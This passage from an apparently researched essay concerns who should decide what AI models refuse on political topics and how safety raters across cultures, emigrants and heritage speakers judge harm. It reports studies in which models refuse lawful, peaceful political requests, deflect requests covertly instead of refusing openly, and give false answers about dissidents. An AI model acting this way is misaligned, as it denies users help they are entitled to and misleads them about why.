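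### Four possible authorities

A developer could leave such decisions to national law, majority opinion, the groups most at risk or international human rights standards.

National law is the easiest standard to look up. It binds users whether or not the developer agrees with it, and a government can fine or block a company that ignores it. A foreign company has no obvious right to choose which of a country's laws to respect. But Article 112 protects powerful people from those they rule, and its uncertain scope gives a cautious developer a reason to refuse more than the law requires.

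Following majority opinion would mean deferring to citizens rather than to their government. The two can differ, as in Thailand, where the Move Forward Party won the most votes in the 2023 election and was dissolved because it had proposed reforming Article 112. Its vote share doesn't prove that most Thais want reform, since people choose a party for many reasons. A survey couldn't easily settle this, because someone who tells an interviewer what they dislike about the king may be breaking the law. OpenAI has asked the public about its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI surveyed just over 1,000 people from more than 50 countries. That averages about 20 people per country, far too few to find a majority in any of them. Following the majority can also be dangerous. Most people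 in the imaginary country are lowlanders, and they might see nothing wrong with the gardening poster.

The upland families have the best claim to be heard about that poster, because a mob would attack them and not the lowlanders. They would also be the first to notice a threat. It is often harder to say who is most at risk, though. Thai royalists may feel deeply hurt by mockery of the king, but his critics are the ones who go to prison. In a civil war, each side can point to its own dead. Members of a group also disagree, so someone still has to choose who speaks for them.

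One advantage of international human rights standards is that many governments have accepted them. Thailand is a party to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects freedom of expression. Under UN guidance quoted by the Carter Center, a restriction on speech must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim such as protecting other people's rights, and be necessary and proportionate. According to FIDH, the relevant UN human rights bodies have declared Article 112 incompatible with Thailand's obligations. However, China has signed but not ratified the covenant, which binds governments rather than companies. Its terms are also so general that someone with local knowledge has to apply them.

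### The Rabat test

For incitement, there is a more detailed test. OHCHR's *Rabat Plan of Action* (2012), from the UN's human rights office, came out of four regional workshops of experts. It interprets Article 20 of the covenant, which requires governments to ban advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. A statement should be a crime only if it meets all six parts of the test, which the UN guidance quoted by the Carter Center calls "a high threshold". Here is how the Thai budget post does:

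| Part | What it asks | The budget post |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Could the words inflame an existing conflict? | Appeared in a new private group for discussing the monarchy |
| Speaker | Does the speaker have influence over the audience? | A former factory worker, not a public figure |
| Intent | Did the speaker mean to incite hatred? | He shared a call for a petition |
| Content and form | How direct and provocative are the words? | They asked for a review of a budget |
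| Extent | How widely did the words spread? | Among members of one Facebook group |
| Likelihood | Would harm probably follow, and soon? | The likeliest result was more signatures |

The post falls well short of meeting the test. Media Defence's *Module 6* explains that the intent part requires advocacy and incitement, so circulating something is not enough. The test arguably doesn't apply at all, since a king is not a national, racial or religious group.

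The gardening poster comes much closer to passing the test. Its wording is innocent, but the earlier killings, the coming election and its place on the wall beside the workers' hostel make violence likely. Only someone who knows the country can supply those facts, so the test still needs a local expert. The expert has to judge what the words would lead people to do, and the answer "royalists would be furious" doesn't show incitement against anyone.

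A model can't apply the whole test, because it rarely knows who the user is or how many people will read the text. The test also sets the threshold for a crime, and a developer may reasonably refuse some requests that fall below it, such as a racist joke about a classmate. Even so, human rights standards are the best basis for deciding which political requests to refuse. Developers can use national law to decide which risks a model warns users about, and can learn about threats from the groups most at risk.

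### How refusals vary with country, developer and language

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, sent ten models 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. They kept the wording almost identical and changed only the names of the cities and the government, so that the activity took place in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. The four Chinese and four American models in the main comparison refused the following shares of the English requests:

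| Developers | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, a Chinese model, produced a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but declined to do so for Chinese cities, directing the user to official channels.

The Chinese models refused 59.7% of requests to organise people and 32.6% of requests only to express an opinion. They even refused 53.7% of requests to organise in support of the government. This resembles earlier findings about China's internet censors, who targeted collective action more than criticism. But the models also refused 42% of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone. When asked to classify such criticism, three of the four models correctly labelled it as not mobilising people 95.2% of the time, so they weren't mistaking it for mobilisation.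 Teaching these models more about Chinese politics therefore probably wouldn't make them refuse less.

The American models' refusals may partly reflect concern for users, since organising a petition in Beijing can be dangerous. If so, a warning would protect users nearly as well and let them decide.

The language of the request affected how the Chinese models avoided helping. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap between requests about China and those about a foreign democracy was about 42 points smaller than in English. But 23% of the answers in Chinese deflected the request without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English. A test that counted only open refusals would miss these deflections.

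Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics 100 times each. They tested seven of the models in 2023 and the other two in 2025. When asked in Chinese, the four models from China refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the other five between 0% and 2.8%. Models generally refused more often in Chinese than in English, but that difference was much smaller than the difference between the two groups of models.

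Some answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the models from outside China. Pan and Xu can't prove that regulation caused these differences. But the gap was much smaller on less sensitive subjects, so a general lack of ability is an unlikely explanation.

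Restrictions can also affect people in other countries. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models from six companies with seven questions in English, sent from an internet address in Australia. The models were much more likely to criticise the authorities in places such as Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States than in places such as Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, where the law punishes such criticism. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reported that Claude wrote pamphlets against Donald Trump and King Charles but not against Thailand's king. The Board pointed out that a demonstrator in Brisbane might therefore get no help with materials for a protest about events in China or Saudi Arabia.

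The Board could not determine the cause, but it suggested biases in the training data and companies' caution about legal risk as possible causes. Ten places are too few to separate the effect of speech laws from that of other differences between places such as Saudi Arabia and Chile.

A model may refuse a political request for reasons other than censorship. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) notes that some answers counted as refusals were statements that the model had no information about the politician. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) proposes removing the politics from a request and checking whether the model still refuses. If it then complies, the politics probably caused the refusal. This test works for a petition but less well for a threat against a party's supporters, because removing the party may also make the request harmless.

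### What OpenAI promises when it localises a model

Developers face these choices openly when they adapt models for governments. Under the policy in OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), localising ChatGPT may change its language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires OpenAI to leave something out, the company's policy is to tell the user in each affected answer what kind of information is missing and why. OpenAI also rules out helping with persecution or mass surveillance in any deployment.

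The first two promises are hard to reconcile. An account of the Thai monarchy without the criticism has a different balance of facts, even if users are told about the omission. Telling them is still much better than deflecting, because they know to look elsewhere. However, the promises about facts and omissions cover products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, so they might not apply to a government's own service built on its models. OpenAI's example, a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia, doesn't test the policy much, since a democracy's school curriculum is unlikely to require many omissions.

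### Choosing experts who can safely disagree

A government can control local experts without choosing each one. Under the Chinese standard, annotators must pass an assessment that includes knowledge of the relevant laws, and they can later lose their authorisation. Any careful project tests its annotators, but when the test covers the state's own definition of subversion, people who reject that definition are likely to fail or keep quiet. Any agreement among the remaining annotators is therefore weak evidence of what Chinese people think. A research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, DeepSeek and Alibaba's cloud business were among the organisations that drafted the standard.

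Thai experts face a more direct danger. To test how a model handles insults to the king, someone has to write some, and anyone who sees the file could report the writer to the police. An expert in Bangkok therefore has good reason to label all criticism of the king harmful, whatever they privately believe. Critics who have left the country can speak more freely, but they may know less about current attitudes there. *XL-SafetyBench* required its raters to have a degree and long residence, but neither protects an expert from this pressure.

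A project can reduce the pressure on experts by asking them to describe who would be hurt, how, and what the law says, instead of asking whether the model should refuse. It should let them answer anonymously and keep minority opinions along with the reasons for them.

It should also question any "local harm" whose only victim is the government's reputation. That check would rule out "harming the national image" but not ethnic hatred. It isn't foolproof, because governments usually argue that censorship prevents disorder, and sometimes they are right. The Oversight Board ordered Meta to remove the unverifiable claims about Raya Kobo, but it had a war and readers' comments about revenge as evidence of the risk.

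A Thai official could fairly reply that a list of harms approved in San Francisco is political too. OpenAI designed its programme for governments to fit the Trump administration's goal of beating China in AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025). The US Federal Trade Commission has also proposed a policy against "ideologically motivated distortions" in models' answers, which Calvert (2026) describes in *Chilling Political Dissent*. Even the Oversight Board relied partly on ratings from Freedom House, an American organisation, to classify countries, according to its article *An Export We Don't Want*. A permissive model isn't neutral either, because it can expose users to legal risks that its developer in California doesn't face. For example, someone in Bangkok may go to prison for posting a joke about the king that the model wrote.

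The official is right that no list is neutral, but some are easier to challenge. Americans can criticize OpenAI's policy in print without risking prison, whereas Thais have gone to prison for proposing to reform the monarchy. A developer can still take the official's point seriously by warning users in Thailand about Article 112. If Thai law forces the developer to refuse their requests, it can tell them so, and it has no reason to refuse the same request from a user in Brisbane.

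## How far do raters from one culture agree about what is harmful?

Many safety tests rely on very few raters per country or language. *XL-SafetyBench* used two for each country, and Neuwinger and colleagues had one or two for each language. So few raters are enough only if people who share a culture mostly agree about what is harmful.

If 60% of a country's adults would call a certain answer harmful and 40% would call it safe, two adults chosen at random will disagree 48% of the time. Both will call it harmful 36% of the time and safe 16% of the time. When they agree, they therefore share the minority view in 31% of cases.

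### Calculating agreement

The following (invented) results are for two raters who each judged the same 100 answers:

| | Second rater: harmful | Second rater: safe |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: harmful | 20 | 15 |
| First rater: safe | 5 | 60 |

They agree on 80 answers. The first rater calls 35% of the answers harmful and the second 25%, so if they had labelled at random at those rates, they would have agreed 0.35 × 0.25 + 0.65 × 0.75 = 57.5% of the time. Therefore:

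kappa = (0.80 − 0.575) / (1 − 0.575) = 0.53

This is close to the average of 0.50 in Tonneau and colleagues' Twitter study.

Kappa also depends on how common harmful answers are. If two raters each call 10 of 100 answers harmful but only five of those are the same, they agree on 90 answers, yet kappa is just 0.44. This makes kappas from different tests hard to compare.

### Error, ambiguity and values

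A low kappa doesn't show why raters disagree. One of them may have made a mistake, or the text may be ambiguous, for example because it could be sarcastic. The raters may also understand the text the same way but have different values or draw the line between rude and harmful in different places.

A difference in strictness can't explain all the disagreements in the table. If the first rater were simply stricter, that rater would have called all 20 disputed answers harmful, but the second rater alone called five of them harmful.

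Careless errors are the easiest cause of disagreement to reduce. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) removed 19 of the 123 raters in *DICES Dataset* for low-quality work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

Disagreement caused by ambiguity is harder to separate from disagreement about values. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) analysed an older set of social media posts in which three people had labelled each post hateful, offensive or normal and highlighted the words that justified their choice. The annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the posts used for training. When one chose "hateful" and another "offensive", they had usually highlighted much the same words, and their highlights overlapped about as much as those of annotators who agreed. They had evidently noticed the same things, so carelessness is an unlikely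 explanation. Ambiguity is still possible, because two people can highlight the same sarcastic sentence when only one of them takes it literally.

### Variation between and within countries

*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung et al., 2023) compares how people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States labeled 1,580 English posts as hateful or not. Five people from each country judged each post, and the majority decided that country's label. All five countries' labels matched on only 56.2% of posts. Of the country pairs, Australia and Britain agreed most often (83.7%) and Singapore and South Africa least often (74.0%).

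To test whether nationality mattered, the researchers repeatedly drew random groups of five from the 25 people who had judged each post. Two random groups agreed on about 81% of posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. Pairs of countries agreed on 78.8% on average, 2.62 standard deviations lower. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only about two percentage points. Random groups disagreed on about 19% of posts, so most of the disagreement between countries would probably have occurred even if nationality made no difference. The gap was larger between Singapore and South Africa, which agreed about seven points less often than random groups did, but their annotators also came from different recruitment services.

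People within each country did not agree very well either. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa that can handle more than two raters, ranged from 0.34 in Singapore to 0.46 in the United States. Two of the researchers examined 400 posts on which countries had disagreed and attributed 44% of the disagreements to ambiguity, especially sarcasm, and 38% to subjective matters such as personal bias. Their own kappa was only 0.56 before they discussed their answers, so judging the causes of disagreement is also partly subjective.

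For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions, to rate how offensive English comments were. Participants also completed a questionnaire about moral values such as loyalty, equality and respect for authority, and the researchers used their answers to sort them into six groups with similar values.

People from the same region generally agreed slightly more with each other than with outsiders, but agreement within regions was still very low, from 0.09 to 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When people were grouped by moral values instead, agreement varied more, with 0.18 in one group and 0.07 in another. Neither region nor moral values predicted an individual's ratings well. The researchers deliberately chose many disputed comments, so agreement on ordinary text would be higher.

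Participants could also answer that they didn't understand a comment. North Americans, Western Europeans and people from Oceania did so about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa. Americans probably understood English comments at least as well as Nigerians or Kenyans would, so they may have been more willing to admit confusion. If so, some ratings from other regions were guesses.

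Psychologists have found a similar pattern in values generally. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, analysed three sets of surveys, the largest covering 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries and rejected strong claims that culture determines values. Within Europe, countries' average scores differ little compared with the spread of scores inside each country.

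Suppose people in one country are stricter on average about what is harmful than people in another, by half of the standard deviation within each country. If the countries are the same size, about 94% of the total variation in strictness is among people in the same country. A random person from the stricter country would be stricter than a random person from the other only 64% of the time. A project with one rater in each country would therefore misjudge which country is stricter in more than a third of cases.

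That 6% is close to what researchers find in real safety ratings. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, reanalysed eight datasets, including those of Lee, Jung and colleagues and Davani and colleagues. In simplified form, their model is:

rating = overall average + effect of cultural zone + rater's own strictness + item's severity + leftover

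A cultural zone is a group of countries with similar answers in the World Values Survey. Adding raters' zones to the model reduced the unexplained differences in their strictness by about 5% on average. Adding age, gender and ethnicity together reduced them by about as much. The zone still improved predictions in six of the eight datasets after the researchers accounted for those traits, so culture has an effect of its own. However, most of the variation is between individuals.

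However, this model can underestimate the influence of culture because it gives each zone a single effect for all items. If people in one zone are stricter about blasphemy but more relaxed about swearing, the two differences can cancel out.

### Items that only one culture finds harmful

Saakyan and colleagues looked for items that raters from one part of the world probably considered unsafe and raters from everywhere else considered safe. They divided countries into four groups by how traditional or secular they are and how much their people value self-expression over security. One comment told the Roman Catholic Church to "wise up". All five raters from one traditional group of countries found it offensive, but none of the eight from a secular group did.

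In most of the datasets, about 10% of items met this definition, though some may have done so by chance. An item could count with only three raters from each of two groups, if all three in one group called it unsafe and only one in the other did. With that few raters, the method would count about 22% of items even if both populations were evenly split on whether each item was unsafe. Under a stricter threshold, the overall share fell to about 3%.

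The best evidence comes from 990 chatbot conversations that Aroyo and colleagues also published. In this analysis, each conversation had about 50 raters, who lived in India and the United States. The method flagged 13% of the conversations. In most of those, the group that found the conversation unsafe was the one containing the Indian raters, so a company that asked only Americans would have missed those objections.

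Tasawong and colleagues noticed that their Southeast Asian annotators disagreed more about cultural content, such as criticism of Thailand's royal family, than about general topics. The researchers labelled a text "sensitive" either when the annotators reached no clear majority or when most of them thought it might upset some people. The label therefore combines topics that annotators agreed were delicate with topics on which they disagreed.

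About half of the requests about things people should not do were labelled "sensitive", ranging from 37% in the Thai set to 70% in the Tamil set from Singapore. The annotators agreed well on which texts were safe or harmful but much less on which were sensitive. The paper shows this in charts of how often they confused the labels but does not report a kappa score.

Annotators labelled 35% of the Thai requests harmful but only 4% of the Burmese ones. The gap could reflect a difference between Thailand and Myanmar, or between the few people who did the labelling. The project had six Burmese and 15 Thai annotators, and all 50 of its annotators were students at a top university.

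### Disagreement among users of one chatbot

For their main set of 350 conversations with a chatbot, Aroyo and colleagues used only raters in the United States, balanced by age and ethnicity. After they removed the unreliable raters, 104 people remained who had judged every conversation. Each person answered 16 questions, and a single "yes" made that person's verdict count as unsafe.

A company safety expert also judged each conversation and disagreed with the majority of the 104 raters in 34% of cases. In 30% of all conversations, the expert called the conversation unsafe and the majority called it safe. The experts wrote the company's rating guidelines, so they may have applied its policy more strictly, or they may have recognised risks that ordinary users missed. In either case, expert and majority ratings can't be substituted for each other, even within one country.

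Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, tried to predict who would disagree about harm. They had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI model on a scale from 0 to 100. Most of the requests were borderline, such as one asking which objects the academic literature most often documents in cases of self-harm. The raters' traits, including age, education, politics, empathy and values, explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the researchers allowed for combinations of traits. The content of the requests explained 27%. Much of the rest is probably individual judgment or inconsistency, which recruiting by demographic group would not capture.

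### Party differences and second-hand judgments

Politics can divide a country more than those averages suggest. Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023), in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, had at least six Democrats, six Republicans and six Independents rate each of 2,310 YouTube comments on American news videos. Democrats and Independents agreed best, with a kappa of only 0.43. On comments about guns, some pairs of groups had a negative kappa, meaning they agreed less often than chance would predict.

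The raters also predicted what would offend people with other political views. Democrats and Independents agreed more about what would offend Republicans than any other two groups agreed about the third, but their predictions were often wrong. Republicans were the worst at predicting what would offend the other two groups.

Raters who are asked what "people in your country" would find harmful may agree with each other and still be wrong. Two professors in Bangkok, for example, may give the same answer about Thai villagers because they share a mistaken idea of them. Projects should ask raters for their own views, and ask the villagers for theirs.

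### What a majority vote leaves out

Suppose researchers in the imaginary country show the gardening poster to a representative panel of 80 lowlanders and 20 uplanders, and explain where and when it would appear. Eight of the lowlanders and 18 of the uplanders call it harmful. The researchers could report this in several ways:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Safe |
| Full distribution of labels | 26% harmful |
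| Average with equal weight for each group | 50% harmful |
| Separate results for each group | 10% of lowlanders, 90% of uplanders |

The majority vote discards the view of nearly every upland rater. A larger panel wouldn't change this, because 260 of 1,000 raters would lose the vote just as 26 of 100 did.

Keeping the full distribution of ratings shows that raters disagree, but 26% could also mean that about a quarter of each group dislikes a rude joke. Only separate results for each group show that the people a mob would attack see the danger and most of the others don't.

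Giving an affected group more weight can protect it, but someone has to choose the group and the weight. With equal weights, the poster is exactly on the 50% line, so the decision depends on how the researchers treat a tie. If they let any group's majority veto an answer, the uplanders are protected from the poster, but royalists could veto every joke about a king. Muhumuza and colleagues also warn that rating threats against one's own community can be distressing, and recommend fair pay, voluntary participation and mental health support.

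The researchers tested whether making better use of the labels would help a classifier. One version learned only the majority label, a second learned the proportions of annotators who chose each label, and a third learned to imitate individual annotators and averaged the results. All three were right about 80% of the time on posts where annotators had agreed, but only 55–58% on disputed posts. The third was the least accurate on disputed posts, but it was also much less confident when it confused hateful posts with offensive ones, and a developer can send uncertain cases to people. The comparison favours the first version because it treats the majority label as the right answer, so a model gets no credit for correctly reproducing a minority's view.

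Deliberation, in which people discuss a case before deciding, can correct errors and clear up ambiguity, which counting votes can't. A lowlander who has forgotten the radio broadcasts might change their mind after an uplander describes them. Deliberation can also produce general rules. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes Collective Constitutional AI, which used public deliberation to choose principles for a model. The resulting model was less biased on nine social dimensions and did equally well on standard tests.

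But people may also agree because one gives in. An upland harvest worker, for example, may not want to contradict a lowland employer. The two researchers who classified the causes of disagreement about hate speech reached full agreement after discussion, but that doesn't show that their final answers were right. Researchers should collect each rater's judgment privately before any group discussion and keep it alongside the group's decision.

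### How many raters, and which?

The usual three to five raters per item are too few for many purposes, though the number needed depends on the data and on what the researchers measure. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) simulated a comparison between two models, one of which they had made worse by randomly changing 30% of its responses. With the 350 chatbot conversations, the most efficient designs used 40 to 100 raters per conversation. With a set of social media comments, one rater per comment was often enough.

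They also found that results look more certain than they are if researchers ignore that the same people rate many items. If five Koreans each rate 1,000 answers, they produce 5,000 ratings, but those ratings reflect the views of only five people.

Describing a population's opinion is a separate problem. If researchers choose raters at random and each gives an honest opinion, the majority of the panel will differ from the majority of the population this often:

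| Raters | 60% of people call the answer harmful | 80% of people call it harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% |
| 3 | 35% | 10% |
| 5 | 32% | 6% |
| 25 | 15% | Less than 0.1% |
| 101 | 2% | Almost never |

Five raters are enough when opinion is lopsided but not when it is closely divided. To estimate what share of people consider an answer harmful, 100 random raters give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and 25 give about 20. Researchers need these numbers of raters for each group whose view they want to report, so a panel of 100 with 20 uplanders gives only a rough estimate of how many uplanders object.

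A project can't afford 100 raters for every item, but it can show each item to a small panel first and send any that even one person calls harmful to a larger panel. If five people are chosen at random, there is a 22% chance that all five will call the gardening poster safe. With three lowlanders and two uplanders, the chance falls below 1%. Choosing the right five people can therefore matter more than adding raters when the danger is to a minority.

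Models can help with this selection. Saakyan and colleagues trained a small model that was moderately good at picking out items on which cultures disagreed. But the models they tried could not reliably predict how each group would rate an item, so people still have to do the rating.

Saakyan and colleagues recommend balancing the larger panel by cultural background as well as age, gender and ethnicity. Within one country, a team should also include people from different regions, religions, education levels and political camps, and particularly people the harm would affect. Requiring good English would exclude many of them.

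Some factual questions don't need a panel. One historian can establish that a radio station used the phrase "weed the gardens" before the killings, and anyone can check the recordings. But whether people in the country consider the poster harmful is a question about their opinions, so it does need a panel. A team that can afford only two raters can still publish their answers, as long as it presents them as the judgment of two people.

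## Can emigrants and heritage speakers stand in for residents?

A company in California that needs Amharic speakers can often find them nearby. It can pay them like any other employee and let them work in a secure office. If they are citizens or permanent residents, export controls are less of an obstacle. They may also feel freer to criticise the Ethiopian government than people in Addis Ababa do. Projects tend to recruit whoever is easy to reach. The 15 annotators for *CulturALL* (2026), a test of models' cultural competence, were volunteers from universities and industrial research labs, and half of the 20 annotators for *XL-SafetyBench* were its co-authors.

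Some speakers who live abroad emigrated as adults, while heritage speakers grew up abroad and learned the language at home. The two groups have different gaps in their knowledge.

### What heritage speakers know

Listening is usually heritage speakers' strongest skill, according to *Heritage Languages* (Polinsky and Kagan, 2007). Their speech ranges from near-native to halting, and many never learned to read or write the language. A child who hears Korean from her parents but answers in English may still understand family conversation well at 20.

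What heritage speakers learned also depends on what their parents spoke. Most Vietnamese speakers in Orange County, California, use a southern dialect, while Vietnamese textbooks teach a standard based on the northern one. Korean has six levels of formality, and heritage speakers know only the one or two that families use at home. They could judge whether a model-written text to a friend sounds natural, but probably not whether a forged letter from a prosecutor does.

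Researchers can measure heritage speakers' fluency by having them tell a story from pictures and counting their words per minute. The slowest speak at about 30% of the average native rate, while some nearly match that average. In a study of Russian, which has three grammatical genders, heritage speakers who used only two tended to speak more slowly than those who kept all three. A project could therefore use a few minutes of storytelling as a rough test of fluency, though the test would not measure cultural knowledge.

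Wiese, Alexiadou and colleagues (2022), in *Heritage Speakers as Part of the Native Language Continuum*, tested formal and informal language directly. Participants watched a video of a minor car accident and described it to a friend by voice message and text, and to the police by voice message and written report. The participants were heritage speakers of Greek, Russian and Turkish in Germany and the United States, heritage speakers of German in the United States, and people who had grown up with only one language. Heritage speakers who had not studied their heritage language at school tended to give formal and informal descriptions that were more alike, presumably because they had had little contact with formal language.

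People who had grown up with one language also departed from standard grammar, and in some respects they varied more than the bilinguals. Wiese and colleagues conclude that heritage speakers are native speakers. The linguists Montrul and Polinsky agree, but they expect a *proficient* native speaker to have mastered formal writing too. The disagreement matters for recruitment because an advertisement for "native speakers" could attract people who have never read a contract in the language. The experiment also tested only stronger heritage speakers, since participants had to use the language regularly with close family and be able to write it.

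Neither study measured knowledge of recent slang. Heritage speakers probably know less of it than residents do, because they learn much of their vocabulary from parents who may have emigrated decades ago. Heritage speakers who regularly watch the same video channels as teenagers in Seoul could be an exception.

### How emigrants' knowledge ages

People who emigrate as adults have usually been to school in the language and know its formal registers. Polinsky and Kagan mention small groups of Russian émigrés in France and Germany who kept up the standard language of literature and schools until recently. Emigrants' knowledge of the country is more likely than their language to go out of date. In Daily Baltic's *Distance and disengagement kept some Latvians abroad from voting* (2026), one emigrant said she had not voted in Latvia's October 2026 election because she didn't know enough about politics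 there. An Indian who left Delhi at the end of 2024 may still think "digital arrest" is the country's most urgent scam, although complaints have fallen sharply since.

How much this matters depends on how fast the subject changes. If a fixed share of the facts in some area goes out of date each year, and an emigrant learns nothing new, then:

share of current facts still known = (1 − yearly turnover)^(years away)

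Suppose new coded insults replace 20% of the old ones each year, while only 2% of taboos change. After five years abroad, an emigrant would know 33% of the current insults but 90% of the current taboos. These rates are invented, and the calculation underestimates what someone who calls home every day would know. Still, it shows why the same person could judge funeral customs well but this year's payment fraud poorly.

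Even an emigrant who reads the news daily may miss things that newspapers rarely report, such as what rent costs in a provincial town, which app people use to pay a taxi driver, or which nickname for a minority has recently become insulting.

### Votes at home and abroad

Election results offer a way to compare emigrants' political views with those of residents. *Fujimori wins Peru on votes from Peruvians who don't live there* (Buttermann, 2026) reports that the conservative Keiko Fujimori won 63.3% of the vote abroad in Peru's June 2026 presidential runoff. Subtracting those votes from the final totals in Andina's *Peru's ONPE at 100%* leaves her with about 49.9% at home. Her vote share was therefore about 13 points higher abroad than at home, which was enough to change the winner.

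Hungary's parliamentary election in April 2026 is more revealing, because Hungarian citizens abroad vote in two ways. Those who still have a registered address in Hungary vote at embassies and consulates. Those without one can vote by post, and they are mostly ethnic Hungarians in neighbouring countries. The opposition party Tisza defeated Fidesz, the party of the prime minister, Viktor Orbán, but the two groups abroad voted very differently:

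| Voters | Tisza | Fidesz |
|---|---|---|
| All party-list voters | 53.2% | 38.6% |
| Embassy voters (exit poll) | 80% | 7% |
| Postal voters | 13.8% | 84.2% |

The overall result comes from Political Capital (2026), which monitored the election with five other Hungarian organisations, and the postal result comes from The Loop's *Hungary’s electoral system and the 2026 minority vote*. The embassy figures are less certain because they come from an unofficial poll of 3,905 voters in ten countries, reported in Daily News Hungary's *Diaspora voters overwhelmingly back Tisza* (2026). But they are plausible, since Fidesz won less than 19% of embassy votes in the 2024 European election, according to Daily News Hungary's *Why record overseas and transfer voting registrations could boost Hungary’s Tisza Party* (2026).

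The postal result is also an imperfect measure of opinion. Political Capital reports that groups close to Fidesz collected ballots in Romania and Serbia while canvassing for the party, and that the authorities sent thousands of ballots to dead people. Even so, a project that recruited "Hungarian speakers abroad" could get opposite views of Orbán depending on whether it advertised in London or in a Hungarian-speaking town in Romania. Many people in such a town are not emigrants, because their families already lived there when the border moved.

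Emigrants are not reliably more liberal than residents. In the first round of Romania's presidential election in May 2025, the far-right candidate George Simion won 61% of the vote abroad (Agerpres, *PresidentialElection2025/Partial count abroad*, 2025), compared with 41% overall (Deloy, *Far-right candidate George Simion pulls ahead in the first round*, 2025). Emigrants' votes also varied by host country. Simion won most of the diaspora vote in Europe, but Romanian citizens in Moldova overwhelmingly chose the pro-EU candidate Nicușor Dan (Veridica, *Voting split abroad*, 2025).

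Emigrants can also be active in a conflict back home. During the war in Tigray, diaspora groups on opposing sides ran rival Twitter campaigns and gave supporters pre-written tweets to post. An Ethiopian in Washington may therefore be as partisan as a resident of Addis Ababa, and a project should ask raters about such involvement before relying on a single rater's view of a post about the war.

### Who leaves, and why

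Living abroad may change people's views, but emigrants often differ from their neighbours before they leave. Some need money or a degree to get a visa. Others belong to an ethnic group that the government or a mob has attacked, or leave because they oppose the government.

The imaginary country shows how much this selection can matter. On its representative panel of residents, 10% of lowlanders and 90% of uplanders called the gardening poster harmful, or 26% overall. Suppose many uplanders fled after the killings, so they make up 60% of emigrants. If nobody's opinion changes, 58% of emigrants will call the poster harmful. If most emigrants are instead lowland students on scholarships and only 5% are uplanders, the figure will be 14%.

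Researchers can correct for ethnicity by weighting each group by its share of the home population, which brings both figures back to 26%. Correcting for people's reasons for leaving is difficult, because an uplander who fled may be more afraid of the poster than one who stayed, and weighting by ethnicity doesn't remove that difference.

The same problem makes it hard to tell whether emigrants speak more freely than residents or think differently. Euronews' *Russians abroad voted overwhelmingly against Putin's party, polls show* (2026) reports polls in which Russians who voted abroad in September 2026 opposed Vladimir Putin's party eight to one, unlike the official results. Some residents may share that view and hide it, but opponents of Putin also had more reason to leave. Emigrants with relatives in Russia may still keep quiet.

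Emigrants who volunteer for safety work are a self-selected subset of an already selected group. In Zegarra (2026), *Voters outside Peru defined this year's razor-thin election*, the political scientist Marcela Ríos Tobar puts turnout at under 13% for diasporas in general and 61% for people at home. If the volunteers, like those who vote, are unusually interested in their country's affairs, they may be better informed than most emigrants but less typical in their opinions.

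### What benchmarks require

Cultural benchmarks have very different rules about who counts as a local. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026), which tested models' everyday cultural knowledge, had one of the stricter rules. The table also includes MuDAS, the dataset of Arabic comments labelled for sexism.

| Project | Language | Time in the country | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *XL-SafetyBench* | Native | At least 15 years | Degree and relevant expertise |
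| *LLMs as Cultural Archives* | Native | At least 10 years | Both parents are natives living there |
| *CulturALL* | Native or near-native | More than 5 years if near-native | None |
| MuDAS | Native | Living there now | Born there, with its nationality |

*XL-SafetyBench* sets its residence requirement as a total number of years, which doesn't show how recent someone's knowledge is. A 40-year-old woman who left Korea at 16 meets the requirement, although she left before she was old enough to sign a jeonse lease. The requirement does exclude most heritage speakers, whereas a heritage speaker who has never visited the country could count as a native speaker for *CulturALL*.

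Projects don't always follow their own rules closely. The annotator for Japanese in *CulturALL* was a Chinese national who had studied the language for ten years but lived in Japan for only one. The annotators for Korean and Spanish were also Chinese, and the paper lists their years of study but no residence. They may know those languages very well, but years of study are poor evidence that someone knows a country's customs.

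Strict rules can also exclude people with useful knowledge. Requiring both parents to be natives shuts out many children of immigrants, who may be the first to recognise an insult aimed at immigrants. Projects would learn more by asking when candidates last lived in the country, which part they lived in, how often they go back and whom they talk to there.

### The missing comparison

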